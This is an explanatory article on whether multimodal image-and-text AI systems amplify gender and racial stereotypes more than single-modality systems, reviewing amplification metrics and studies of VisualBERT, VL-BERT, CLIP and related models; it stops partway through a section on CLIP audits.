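# Bias amplification in multimodal AI: do systems that combine images and text stereotype more than systems that use one of them?

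## What does it mean for a multimodal system to amplify a stereotype?

A multimodal AI system takes in or produces more than one kind of data, or modality, which here mostly means images and text. A single-modality system, such as a text-only language model or an image-only classifier, handles just one. Multimodal systems describe photographs for blind users, answer questions about pictures and draw new ones on request. They also reproduce stereotypes about gender, race and culture, such as portraying nurses as women and engineers as men. Several research groups have reported that combining images with text makes these stereotypes worse. Whether that is true depends heavily on what the system is compared with, and studies that use the word "amplification" often make quite different comparisons.

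### The systems

Joint image-and-text encoders, such as VisualBERT and LXMERT, date from around 2019 and take an image and a sentence together as input. An object detector picks out regions of the image, and a shared module then learns how the regions and words relate to one another. The encoder outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word, sentence or image so that similar things lie close together. Researchers can also blank out a word in the sentence and see which word the model predicts. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) distinguishes these encoders from CLIP by their shared module.

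OpenAI's CLIP encodes images and text separately. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained its two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. The model learned to match captions to images because training pulled the embeddings of true pairs together and pushed all other combinations in the batch apart. CLIP can therefore score the similarity between an image and a sentence, which lets it classify images without further training. For example, it can compare a picture with "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse" and choose the phrase whose embedding is closer to the picture's.

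An image captioner writes one sentence about an image. In the usual design, as described by Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, a vision model turns the image into numerical features and sometimes labels, and a language model then writes the caption word by word, conditioning each word on the ones before it. Either model can introduce bias. The vision model may detect a football only when a masculine-looking person stands next to it, or after writing "A woman", the language model may continue with whatever usually follows those words.

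Chat models with vision take a picture and a question, and reply in words. Developers usually build them from a large language model already trained on text, a vision encoder (often related to CLIP's) and a small adaptor that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process alongside words. Most of the system is therefore an ordinary language model and has the tendencies of one.

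Text-to-image generators work in the opposite direction, turning a written prompt into an image. Stable Diffusion, which researchers have examined most because its training data are public, starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a picture that fits the prompt. A prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" doesn't specify the engineer's gender, but the picture has to show somebody, so the model fills in the missing detail. Some recent systems both read and generate images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) divides them into models that produce an image token by token, as they would a text, and models that use a diffusion process, either inside the same network or in a separate one.

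### Stereotypes and representational harm

A stereotype is a generalised association between a social group and a trait, role or object. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, add that the association helps to keep a harmful social hierarchy in place. They also draw on an older distinction between allocational harm, where a system unfairly deprives people of opportunities or resources such as jobs, loans or housing, and representational harm, where its outputs affect what people believe about a group and therefore the group's standing in society. Systems that tag, caption or draw pictures are seldom used to allocate opportunities or resources, so the worry about them is mostly representational.

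Stereotyping is one of four representational harms on their list. A tagging system can also demean a group (by labelling a religious group's wedding clothes a costume), erase it (by failing to recognise a person in a hijab as a person) or reify it (by treating a social category as a natural fact that anyone can see in a photograph). *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) applies much the same list to algorithmic systems in general. A system can stereotype without making a mistake. Some taggers attach words for professions to men and words for looks to women. Every tag may be correct, but the pattern still suggests that men matter for their work and women for their appearance.

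Amplification is narrower than bias. A system amplifies a bias when the bias in its output is stronger than the bias in some stated point of comparison. If a generator learned from images in which 5% of plumbers are women, and 5% of the plumbers it draws are women, it has reproduced a bias without amplifying it. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that removing amplification only returns a model to the level of bias in its training set. A model with an amplification score of zero can therefore still be unfair.

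### Four points of comparison

The oldest approach tests whether a model's output is more skewed than its training data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that women made up 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training images but only 10% of the engineers it generated, though the gap depended on which training images they counted. Another approach compares the output with real-world statistics instead, such as the share of women in an occupation.

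One way to measure amplification is to compare a multimodal model with a text-only or image-only model that resembles it as closely as possible. Ross, Katz and Barbu (2020) did this for embeddings in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* and found that the biases in image-and-text models were equal to or larger than those in text-only models. Another way is to give a single model the same situation once as text and once as an image. For *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) turned an existing set of written questions about social bias into generated pictures and gave both versions to 23 chat models. *Edu-MMBias* (2026) includes a similar test of GPT-4o in educational settings.

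An example with an invented occupation shows how much the verdicts can differ. Suppose we show a vision-capable chat model photographs of a man and a woman in a harbour office and ask which of them is the tide clerk. The pictures don't show who the clerk is, so the model should abstain by answering "unknown". Suppose it instead picks the man 80% of the time and the woman 20%.

| Point of comparison | Share of men | Does 80% count as amplified? |
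|---|---|---|
| Tide clerks in the training images | 85% | No |
| Tide clerks in the labour statistics | 60% | Yes |
| Answers of the original text-only language model to a written version | 80% | No |
| Answers of the same chat model to a written version | 65% | Yes |

Two honest researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same output. The lower half of the table is more instructive. Developers might take a language model that chooses the man 80% of the time, add vision, and then train the combined model to be more careful with written questions. If the figure falls to 65% for written questions but stays at 80% for pictures, the model would show more bias with images than with text. The difference would arise because the correction did not carry over to pictures, not because adding vision created a new stereotype.

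The choice of baseline can also change the result for real models. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) recorded how a text-only model that fills in blanks matched occupations with "he" and "she", then scored the same outputs against several baselines, with positive numbers meaning amplification. The model scored 0.137 against an even split between the two pronouns, 0.037 against English Wikipedia, which was one of its training sources, and −0.125 against United States labour statistics, meaning its outputs were less skewed than those statistics.

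That experiment also shows why comparing a model with its training data or with the world cannot establish whether mixing modalities causes amplification. A model that had never processed an image still scored above zero against its own training text. If a captioner or an image generator does the same, the cause may be something that all trained models share. Only the comparison with a single-modality model and the comparison of inputs vary the modality itself. The first is difficult to interpret because two models that differ in modality usually also differ in size, data and later tuning. The second is difficult because a picture and a sentence never give the model quite the same task: the sentence states that one person is a man and the other a woman, whereas the model has to work that out from the picture.

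### The first measure: *Men Also Like Shopping*

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced the measure that most later ones derive from in *Men Also Like Shopping*. It compares a model's predictions with its training data, and they applied it to two sets of photographs. In imSitu, each photograph is labelled with a verb and with who or what fills each of the verb's roles. For *cooking*, the agent might be a woman and the tool a spatula. They dropped verbs that have little to do with people, which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 images. In COCO, the task is to name the objects in a photograph, and they kept 66 kinds of object that often appear with people.

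For an activity or object *o* and a group *g*, they define the bias score as

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c(o, g) counts the images that show *o* together with *g*, and the sum runs over all groups g′. For cooking and women it is simply women's share of the cooks. With two groups, a score above 0.5 means that the activity leans toward *g*. Zhao and colleagues compute the score once from the training labels, b\*, and once from the model's predictions on new images, b̃. The mean amplification is then

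(1/|O|) Σ [ b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g) ]

summed over those pairs in which the training data already lean toward the group, meaning b\*(o, g) > 1/|G|. Here |O| is the number of activities or objects and |G| the number of groups.

Women were about two thirds of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the model's predictions. (The abstract's better-known figures, 33% and 68%, are the gaps between women's share and men's.) The average amplification was 0.050, or five percentage points, across all verbs and 0.036 across COCO's objects. Fewer than half of the verbs showed amplification, but it was larger where the training data were already lopsided, averaging 0.072 for verbs with a bias score over 0.7 toward either gender. To reduce it, Zhao and colleagues forced the predictions over the whole test set to stay within 0.05 of the training ratios. This removed 40.5% of the amplification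 for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

This early system already turned images into words. It scored each possible answer partly by how well the words fitted the image and partly by how well they fitted each other, so when "cooking" was a likely verb, "woman" became a more likely agent regardless of what the image showed. Later researchers would call this a language prior, meaning a model's tendency to favor some answers based on words alone. This could plausibly explain the 84%. But Zhao and colleagues did not test a version without those links between words, so their experiment shows that the system amplified the bias in the data but does not identify the cause.

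### Separating the two directions

A model can overstate the link between women and cooking in two ways. It may recognise a woman and wrongly predict that she is cooking, or recognise cooking and wrongly predict that the cook is a woman. Wang and Russakovsky call the first error attribute-to-task amplification and the second task-to-attribute amplification. This section uses the plainer terms "group-to-task" and "task-to-group". The two errors need different remedies. If a developer stops the model from predicting gender, that eliminates task-to-group amplification, but the model may still wrongly predict cooking when an image shows a woman.

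Their measure gives each direction its own score. For every pair of a group and a task, they compute a change in conditional probability:

- group to task: P(predicted task | true group) − P(true task | true group)
- task to group: P(predicted group | true task) − P(true group | true task)

If a group and a task occur together less often than expected by chance, the metric flips the sign, so that making a rare combination even rarer also counts as amplification. It then averages over all pairs of group and task.

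The toy dataset has 40 women, 30 of whom are painting, and 40 men, 10 of whom are painting. Two hypothetical models make different errors on it. Model A always gets the gender right but reports painting for 36 of the women and 4 of the men. Its group-to-task change is 0.90 − 0.75 = +0.15 for women. For men it is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, which becomes +0.15 after the sign is flipped, so the average is 0.15. Model B always gets the activity right but labels 36 of the 40 painters as women, although only 30 are.

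| | 2017 measure | Group to task | Task to group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (errors about painting) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Model B (errors about gender) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

The 2017 measure depends only on the share of women among predicted painters, which is 90% for both models, so it gives them the same score.

The directional measure also fixes two other faults in the 2017 measure. First, the 2017 measure counts only groups that make up more than an equal share of the people doing a task. Suppose 40 of 50 people in one group paint, 10 of 50 in another and 20 of 30 in a third, and a model gets the first group right, never predicts painting for the second and always predicts it for the third. The 2017 measure gives zero, while the directional measure gives 0.18. Second, the 2017 measure ignores the size of the groups. If 30 of 90 men and 20 of 30 women paint, men make up 60% of the painters,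 so the 2017 measure classifies painting as a male activity even though women are twice as likely to paint. If a model then predicts painting for every woman and no man, the 2017 measure gives −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias, while the directional measure gives +0.33.

These faults affected real results. Men are 56% of the people pictured with ovens in COCO but about 71% of the people in the dataset, so ovens are associated with women. The 2017 model strengthened that association, but the 2017 measure counted the change as an improvement. For keyboards, men's share rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The model over-reported men in pictures of keyboards but under-reported keyboards in pictures of men, so the problem was in the gender label, even though the rise looks like a stereotype about men and technology. Wang and Russakovsky also found that the model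 predicted "man" for 75.6% of images, though the true figure was 71.2%. When they adjusted the decision threshold to correct this, COCO's average amplification on the old measure dropped from 0.040 to 0.001. Much of the 2017 average for objects therefore seems to have come from a general tendency to predict "man" and had little to do with particular objects. They did not repeat this check on imSitu, the source of the cooking figure.

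In a further experiment, they covered up the people in the photographs. The 2017 score went up, which makes it look as though hiding a person's gender made the model more biased. The directional scores show why it rose. Group-to-task amplification fell because less of the person was visible, while task-to-group amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model now had to infer gender from the surroundings.

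Like its predecessor, the directional measure assumes that the training data are the right standard, so a model with perfect accuracy scores zero however skewed the world it describes. Scores also vary considerably between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, so there is reason to distrust small differences reported without error bars. Wang and Russakovsky surveyed 48 fairness papers and found that 25 reported no error bars. Counting pairs works best with a fixed list of tasks. *DPA* (2024) keeps the two directions but replaces the counts with a model trained to predict the task from the group or the reverse. For free-form captions, researchers use "leakage", which measures how well a classifier can guess a person's gender from the rest of the sentence.

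### What the labels can and cannot record

Every figure above depends on a person or program deciding whether someone in a picture is a woman or a man. These decisions record perceived gender, which may not match the person's identity. For COCO, Zhao and colleagues took gender from the human-written captions. They counted an image as showing a man if a caption contained the word "man", and dropped images whose captions mentioned both genders. Wang and colleagues, who used labels for binary gender and for lighter or darker skin, acknowledge that they may have erased or mislabelled some of the people in the pictures. Katzman and colleagues regard the sorting itself as a representational harm, because it denies people the chance to say who they are and reinforces the idea that gender or race is visible, so an audit that sorts people this way also causes a little of the harm it studies.

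The labels for race are even weaker. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used a classifier to label almost 200 million pictured people and had two human annotators check a sample. The two humans agreed only moderately on race and ethnicity, with a kappa of 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The classifier agreed with them nearly as well, at 0.638, but it marked more than half of the people as "unclear". A study of racial stereotypes in such data therefore covers only the minority of people who received a race label, and human annotators don't always agree on those labels. When Girrbach and colleagues tried to trace bias from the data into trained models, their results were clear for gender but inconclusive for race, because too few of the concepts they tested appeared together with people perceived as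 non-white.

People in generated images cannot be asked their race or gender, so one can only approximate how viewers would perceive them. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) does this by measuring each figure's similarity to photographs of real people who stated their own race and gender. Using skin tone instead leaves out hair texture and other features by which people perceive race, although it seems more objective. Rezaei and colleagues left sexual orientation, nationality and transgender identity out of their image benchmark because these attributes have no reliable visual sign, so a comparison of text with images cannot cover them.

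The labeller may also share the biases under study. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to assign gender to both training and generated images, keeping only those it labelled with at least 90% confidence, and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to encode prompts. Girrbach and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. Such errors partly cancel if they are equally common on both sides of a comparison, but if they are more common on one side, for instance because generated figures wear more conventional clothes than photographed ones, the difference in labelling will be measured as amplification.

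## Does joint training on images and text strengthen a language model's stereotypes?

The cleanest way to answer this would be to train a copy of a language model on images as well, then measure stereotyping in both. Early studies only approximated this. Most examined joint image-and-text encoders that extend BERT, a text-only encoder that Google released in 2018, and compared the results with figures for BERT. These models don't hold conversations, so researchers test their embeddings or the words they use to fill in blanks.

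### The embedding association test

The standard tool copies a psychological test of how readily people pair, say, women's names with words about family. The version for embeddings needs two sets of targets, X and Y (men's and women's names), and two sets of attributes, A and B (career words and family words). It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each name w gets an association score:

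s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size then compares the two groups of names:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

Here is a tiny case with invented similarities.

| Name | Similarity to career words | Similarity to family words | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
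| Amy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Lisa | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

The men average 0.15 and the women −0.05, a gap of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.13, so the effect size is about 1.55. Zero would mean no difference between the groups, and a negative value would mean that the women were more strongly linked with careers than the men. With groups of equal size, the effect size cannot exceed 2.

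To check whether such a gap could arise by chance, researchers reshuffle the names between the groups and count how often the gap is at least as large. Four names can form a first and a second pair in six ways, and only the real grouping gives a gap of 0.20, so the p-value is 1/6. A large effect size can therefore rest on very little evidence. The effect size also doesn't measure the absolute size of the gap. If all four scores shrank to a tenth, it would still be 1.55. It measures how cleanly the embeddings separate the two groups, so it is poorly suited to deciding which of two models is more biased.

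In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended the test to sentences by putting each word into a bland template such as "This is John." They warned against reading the number or average size of the effects as an absolute measure of bias. The test can detect an association, but a null result doesn't show that none exists. They also had reason for doubt because two almost identical tests gave very different results in BERT-large, the larger of BERT's two standard sizes. The test that pairs maths and art with men and women gave p = 0.00001, while the version with science in place of maths gave p = 0.14.

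### Adding pictures to the test

Ross and colleagues adapted the test to four joint encoders: VisualBERT, ViLBERT, LXMERT and VL-BERT. They ran 6 tests of gender stereotypes and 7 of racial ones, including the stereotype of the angry Black woman. They paired each attribute word with a picture. Because a picture of a lawyer has to show a particular lawyer, they needed pictures of every attribute for both groups. COCO and Conceptual Captions, another collection of captioned images, had enough suitable pictures for only two of the 13 tests, so the researchers collected a full set from Google Images, which brought the total to 10,228 images. They ran each test on the embedding of a single word, of a whole sentence and of a word within a sentence.

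They first tested whether the encoders were socially biased at all, averaging over pictures of both groups so that the pictures favoured neither. In their summary count for the Google images, 32 of 72 gender results and 51 of 84 race results were significant at the 5% level. These biases were equal to or larger than those in text-only embeddings, which they suggested might be because image datasets are smaller and less diverse than text datasets.

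There is good evidence that the encoders contain stereotypes, but much weaker evidence that they contain more than BERT, because Ross and colleagues took their text-only figures from May and colleagues' earlier paper. Tan and Celis (2019) also ran many of the same tests on BERT in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, so their results can be used to check those figures. The table gives effect sizes for one of these tests, where positive numbers mean that men are associated with careers and women with family.

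| Model | Word | Sentence | Word in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (May and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.08 | not tested |
| BERT-large (Tan and Celis) | −0.51 | −0.57 | −0.04 |
| BERT-base (Tan and Celis) | −0.49 | −0.74 | 0.67 |
| VisualBERT | 0.57 | −0.18 | −0.61 |
| ViLBERT | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| LXMERT | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| VL-BERT | 1.61 | −0.02 | 0.46 |

ViLBERT looks more stereotyped than BERT here. VisualBERT also looks more stereotyped at the level of single words, but less stereotyped than BERT in its other two results. The two text-only papers report opposite signs for BERT-large, presumably because each team ran BERT differently, since both report the same figure, 1.81, for an older model that averages word embeddings. Their word-level figures for BERT-large differ by 0.72, twice the gap between VisualBERT and May and colleagues' figure for BERT.

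When Tan and Celis test names against pleasant and unpleasant words, men's names are closer to the pleasant words in BERT-base, with effect sizes of 0.69 for words and 0.68 for sentences. In VisualBERT, women's names are closer, with effect sizes of −0.66 and −0.74. The bias is about as large but in the opposite direction, so it would be odd to call the change amplification.

Counts of significant results are also inconclusive. By Ross and colleagues' counts, 44% of gender results and 61% of race results were significant for the joint encoders. Tan and Celis, who used a stricter 1% threshold and a somewhat different set of tests, found 32% for gender in BERT-base, 12% for gender in BERT-large, and 58% for race in both. The race figures are nearly the same. The gender figure is higher for the joint encoders, but the looser threshold could account for some of the difference.

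### Does a contrary picture remove the bias?

Ross and colleagues then tested whether visual evidence can override a stereotype. They compared "man" with pictures of male lawyers and male teachers, and "woman" with pictures of female lawyers and female teachers. Since the pictures showed men and women in both jobs, an encoder that relied on that visual evidence should have scored close to zero.

Pictures that contradict a stereotype did not reduce most of the measured biases. On the test that links white Americans' names with pleasant words, VisualBERT's effect size for sentences rose from 0.31 to 1.54. There were some exceptions, such as ViLBERT's effect size on the test of men, women and occupations, which fell from 0.95 to 0.22. Ross and colleagues concluded that contrary pictures weaken the biases somewhat without overcoming them. That may overstate the effect, since their summary lists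 84 significant results out of 156 with these pictures and 83 when the pictures were not restricted to contrary ones.

To find out which modality the bias comes from, the researchers hid either the relevant words or the parts of the image that contained people. In VL-BERT, the sentence-level link between white Americans' names and pleasantness came entirely from the words. It was 0.93 with everything visible, 0.95 with the people hidden and −0.01 with the words hidden. In ViLBERT, either modality was enough to produce the link between men and careers, which was 0.98 with everything visible, 0.87 with the people hidden and 1.00 with the words hidden.

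In an earlier version of their paper, which covered only VisualBERT and ViLBERT, Ross and colleagues concluded that the biases came largely from language, but in the revised version they describe a mixture. VisualBERT's word-level effect for gender and occupation also fell from 0.91 in the earlier version to 0.02 in the revised one. These results are too unstable to support a claim that joint encoders are more biased than BERT.

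### Do biases "compound"?

Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, made a closer comparison (a workshop published the paper in 2022). They studied VL-BERT alone and tested BERT themselves. Both models received a sentence with a gap, such as "The woman is carrying a ___", and no picture. For an object E and a person g, they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the object:

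S(E, g) = ln [ P(E | g) in VL-BERT / P(E | g) in BERT ]

They then subtracted the score for "man" from the score for "woman". A negative result means that the object's association shifted towards men when the model learned from images and captions.

A move towards men is not the same as a stronger stereotype, as two objects with invented probabilities show.

| Object | After "woman", BERT → VL-BERT | After "man", BERT → VL-BERT | Shift | Stereotype |
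|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | 8% → 6% | 1% → 2% | −0.98 | Weaker |
| Briefcase | 2% → 3% | 4% → 8% | −0.29 | Stronger |

Purses and briefcases both become more strongly associated with men. A purse was eight times as likely with a woman as with a man and is now three times as likely, so that stereotype has weakened, while the stereotype linking briefcases to men has strengthened.

Srinivasan and Bisk's actual results followed this pattern. They used three pairs of objects: purse and briefcase, apron and suit, and wine and beer. Purse became more likely with men and less likely with women. Briefcase became more likely with both, especially men. Apron, wine and beer became less likely with both, especially women. If BERT began with the usual stereotypes, these changes strengthened the male ones about briefcases and beer and weakened the female ones about purses, aprons and wine.

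They then took 50 objects and kept the 40 for which most of ten people agreed on the stereotype. VL-BERT's associations mostly matched those people's judgements, and it again linked most of the objects more strongly with men than BERT did. A few stereotypes were weaker in VL-BERT. For example, it still linked cigars with men, but less strongly than BERT did.

Another part of the study gives some support to the claim in the paper's subtitle that biases "compound". For each of the six objects, Srinivasan and Bisk collected 12 photographs, half of them with men and half with women. They changed "person" to "man" or "woman" in the caption, and separately compared the model's output with and without the photograph. For purses, aprons, briefcases and beer, gender in either the words or the picture changed how confidently VL-BERT named the object, and in some cases the model rated a stereotypical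 object as more likely than the one in the photograph. For suits and wine, gender made little difference. So gender can affect a joint encoder's output through the picture as well as the words, one more route than in a text-only model.

The study does not show that VL-BERT stereotypes more than BERT overall, if that is what "compound" means. Showing this would require comparing the strength of each stereotype regardless of its direction, because a general drift towards men strengthens some stereotypes and weakens others. It is also unclear whether images caused the drift. VL-BERT was trained on captions as well as pictures, and captions alone could change which words a language model predicts after "man". Training a copy of BERT on the same captions without the pictures would have separated the two explanations, but Srinivasan and Bisk did not do this.

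### Wrong captions and hurtful words

In *VLStereoSet*, Zhou, Lai and Jiang (2022) turned an existing set of stereotypical sentences into a test with 1,028 images. Each image has three captions. For an image of a woman behaving rudely, they might be "My sister is caring", "My sister is rude" and the meaningless "My sister is hi". The bias score is the percentage of stereotype-breaking images for which a model picks the stereotypical caption. A perfect model would score 0, and one that picked at random would score 33.3.

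Four of the six models scored above 33.3, which Zhou and colleagues took as evidence of stereotyping. But this baseline is too low for a model that can recognise nonsense. A model that always rejects the meaningless caption and chooses at random between the other two would score 50 without any preference for stereotypes. The paper also reports how often each model preferred a sensible caption to the meaningless one, and half of that figure roughly estimates the score the model would get if it had no such preference.

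| Model | Stereotypical caption picked | Expected from a coin toss between sensible captions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 45.7% | 44.0% |
| ViLT | 41.7% | 43.5% |
| VisualBERT | 38.9% | 42.7% |
| LXMERT | 37.4% | 37.1% |
| ALBEF | 32.3% | 42.6% |
| FLAVA | 28.8% | 30.4% |

Only CLIP and LXMERT exceeded the adjusted baseline, both by less than two points. The models were often wrong about the pictures, but their mistakes are weak evidence that they favor stereotypes.

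Zhou and colleagues also tried to separate bias within the caption from bias between the picture and the caption. For gender stereotypes in CLIP and ALBEF, they replaced words like "sister" with "sibling", and then replaced the picture with a blank one. Each step usually made the stereotypical caption less likely, so both sources seemed to contribute. However, they ran this analysis only on pictures for which the model had already picked the stereotypical caption, and almost any change is likely to weaken a preference in cases selected because it was strong. They tested no text-only model, so the study cannot show that pictures increased the bias.

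Ruggeri and Nozza (2023), in *A Multi-dimensional study on Bias in Vision-Language models*, compared VisualBERT, a joint encoder, with BERT. They paired photographs of faces with unfinished sentences about "somebody" or "the individual", and measured the share of a model's ten most likely completions that appeared in a dictionary of hurtful words. The share was 3.24% for VisualBERT. An earlier study had found 2.67% for BERT, using sentences that named the group in words, such as "the woman is good at". BERT's score is more than four fifths of VisualBERT's, although Ruggeri and Nozza describe it as "just over half".

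Their other results cast doubt on their suggestion that showing a social group as an image produces more hurtful completions than naming it. VisualBERT's completions varied little from one photograph to another, which they took as a sign that it made little use of the image. Its rate of hurtful completions was 2.70% for men and 2.69% for women. If the photographs hardly affected the output, the small difference from BERT might come from replacing "the woman" with "somebody", or from the captions on which VisualBERT trained.

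### CoDi and the problem of matching

In *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Sathe, Jain and Sitaram (2024) reported that CoDi, a model that can both take in and produce text and images, showed more gender and age bias than models limited to text or images. Their 1,016 test items describe someone at work without revealing the person's gender, race or age, and the matching pictures show a humanoid robot doing the job. When they asked a model about the worker's gender, the right answer was "no preference".

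They scored the answers with a measure called neutrality:

neutrality = (min(f, m) + n) / (max(f, m) + N)

Here f, m and n count the answers "female", "male" and "no preference", and N is the number of items. A model that always abstains by answering "no preference" scores 1, and one that always answers "male" scores 0. A model that splits its answers evenly between "female" and "male" scores 0.33, so abstaining raises the score more than balance does.

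On direct questions about gender in text alone, CoDi scored 0.254, close to the text-only models LLaMA-Chat (0.267) and Mistral (0.308). GPT-4 scored 0.941. When Sathe and colleagues instead asked the models to cast an actor in the worker's place, CoDi's gender score fell to 0.140. On age, though, it scored 0.246, slightly more neutral than LLaMA-Chat and Mistral.

For image generation, the paper's own counts contradict its claim about gender. From neutral prompts, CoDi produced 691 men, 55 women and 270 pictures with no identifiable gender, while Stable Diffusion XL produced 1,001 men and 12 women. Stable Diffusion XL also skewed more male when the two models turned a picture of a robot into a person. A text-to-image generator is hardly a single-modality model, and CoDi differs in design and training from every model it is compared with.

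The same data also allow a more relevant comparison. Sathe and colleagues describe two chat models with vision, LLaVA and ViPLLaVA, as extensions of LLaMA and Mistral. When all the models were given the full job description, LLaVA was more neutral than LLaMA-Chat on four of six combinations of question type and attribute, although it was also given the robot picture. ViPLLaVA was less neutral than Mistral on all six. The comparison is still imprecise because the text-only versions had their own training as assistants, but adding vision did not shift neutrality in the same direction in both pairs. Researchers have since compared more closely matched models, such as versions of Qwen2.5 with and without vision.

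### From pretraining to use

Even a reliable rise in a model's internal associations would matter only if it affected the model's behavior. Developers usually fine-tune an encoder for a particular task, such as answering questions about pictures, and this may change its biases. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) measured bias amplification relative to the data, both before and after fine-tuning for versions of LXMERT and ALBEF, and only after fine-tuning for BLIP.

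Before fine-tuning, the researchers hid the gendered words in captions, had each model fill them in from the picture and the remaining words, and checked how its guesses co-occurred with the 100 nouns that most often accompany such words. They also trained each model for an extra round on captions in which "person" gradually replaced words like "woman" and "man". In LXMERT, this brought amplification close to zero. They then fine-tuned both the original and the gender-neutral versions and tested them again.

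The improvement did not carry over consistently. On one set of questions about pictures, the gender-neutral version of ALBEF amplified bias less than the original, while the gender-neutral version of BLIP amplified it more. In question answering, every version gave answers that were less gender-biased than the training data. Cabello and colleagues concluded that bias after fine-tuning is independent of bias before it. It would be safer to say that they found no consistent relationship, because they tested few models, mostly fine-tuned each one once, and note that bias scores often fluctuate between runs.

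The extra training also narrowed the gaps in accuracy between questions about men, women and people of unstated gender, a benefit that the bias scores didn't measure. This happened in every type of model on one of the two question sets. But when Cabello and colleagues searched for pictures using captions that mentioned no gender, all the models returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women, whatever their bias scores before fine-tuning. This was partly because the collection had 345 pictures of men and 207 of women.

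## What stereotypes does CLIP hold, and are they stronger than those of single-modality encoders?

Researchers can at least compare joint encoders such as VisualBERT with BERT, the text-only model they extend. CLIP has no such counterpart, because Radford and colleagues trained both of its encoders without weights from an existing image classifier or language model. Its stereotypes must therefore come from its captioned web images and the way it learned from them. Audits have found many stereotypes in CLIP, but it is much harder to establish that they are stronger than those an encoder would learn from the same images or the same captions alone.

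### How CLIP learns, and how it labels

At each training step, CLIP maps N images and their N captions into one shared space and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. Of these N² combinations, only N are true pairs. For image i, the contrastive loss is

loss(i) = −ln [ exp(k · s(i, i)) / Σ exp(k · s(i, j)) ]

where s(i, j) is the similarity between image i and caption j, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and k is a multiplier that the model learns, capped at 100. The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption. CLIP computes the same loss for each caption against all the images, and training adjusts both encoders to reduce the average.

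Suppose a batch has three captions, k is 20, and an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 and 0.20 to the others. The right caption gets a probability of 67% and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the first similarity to 0.35, the probability rises to 84% and the loss falls to 0.17.

Any cue that helps CLIP pick the right caption lowers its loss, even if the cue is unrelated to the caption's meaning. If most photos with "nurse" in the caption show women, CLIP can improve its guesses by moving all photos of women a little closer to the word "nurse", including those unrelated to hospitals.

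When CLIP labels a new image, it uses the same formula to turn the image's similarities to the candidate phrases into probabilities. Small differences in similarity can become large differences in probability. With k at its cap of 100, if an image scores 0.27 for "a photo of a doctor" and 0.25 for "a photo of a nurse", CLIP gives "doctor" a probability of 88% and "nurse" 12%. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a label can get a high probability even if none of them fits.

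CLIP learns associations from web captions, and its shared image-text space extends them to faces and words that never appeared together in training. Whoever writes the labels determines which of these associations can appear in the output. An ordinary image classifier cannot label anyone a criminal unless "criminal" is on its list, but CLIP can once a user adds that label.

### Criminals, animals and members of Congress

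In an early audit, *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI gave the original model 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces with labels for perceived race, gender and age. CLIP could assign 21 labels, of which 14 combined a race with a gender, three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

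| Race label in FairFace | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave Black people non-human labels almost twice as often as it did people of any other group, an association that echoes an old racist insult. It also gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. But White people received crime-related labels more often than Black people did, contrary to the American stereotype.

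Competition between the labels may be part of the reason. Every ordinary label named a race, and CLIP is bad at matching White faces with the word "White", so "thief" could more easily outscore the correct label. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, cite an earlier test in which CLIP gave the White label to only 58.3% of the people whom FairFace labels White, while it labelled 91.3% of the people in the other groups as FairFace does. That explanation would not account for the equally high figure for Indian faces, and Agarwal and colleagues did not repeat the test with a plain "person" label, which could have settled the matter.

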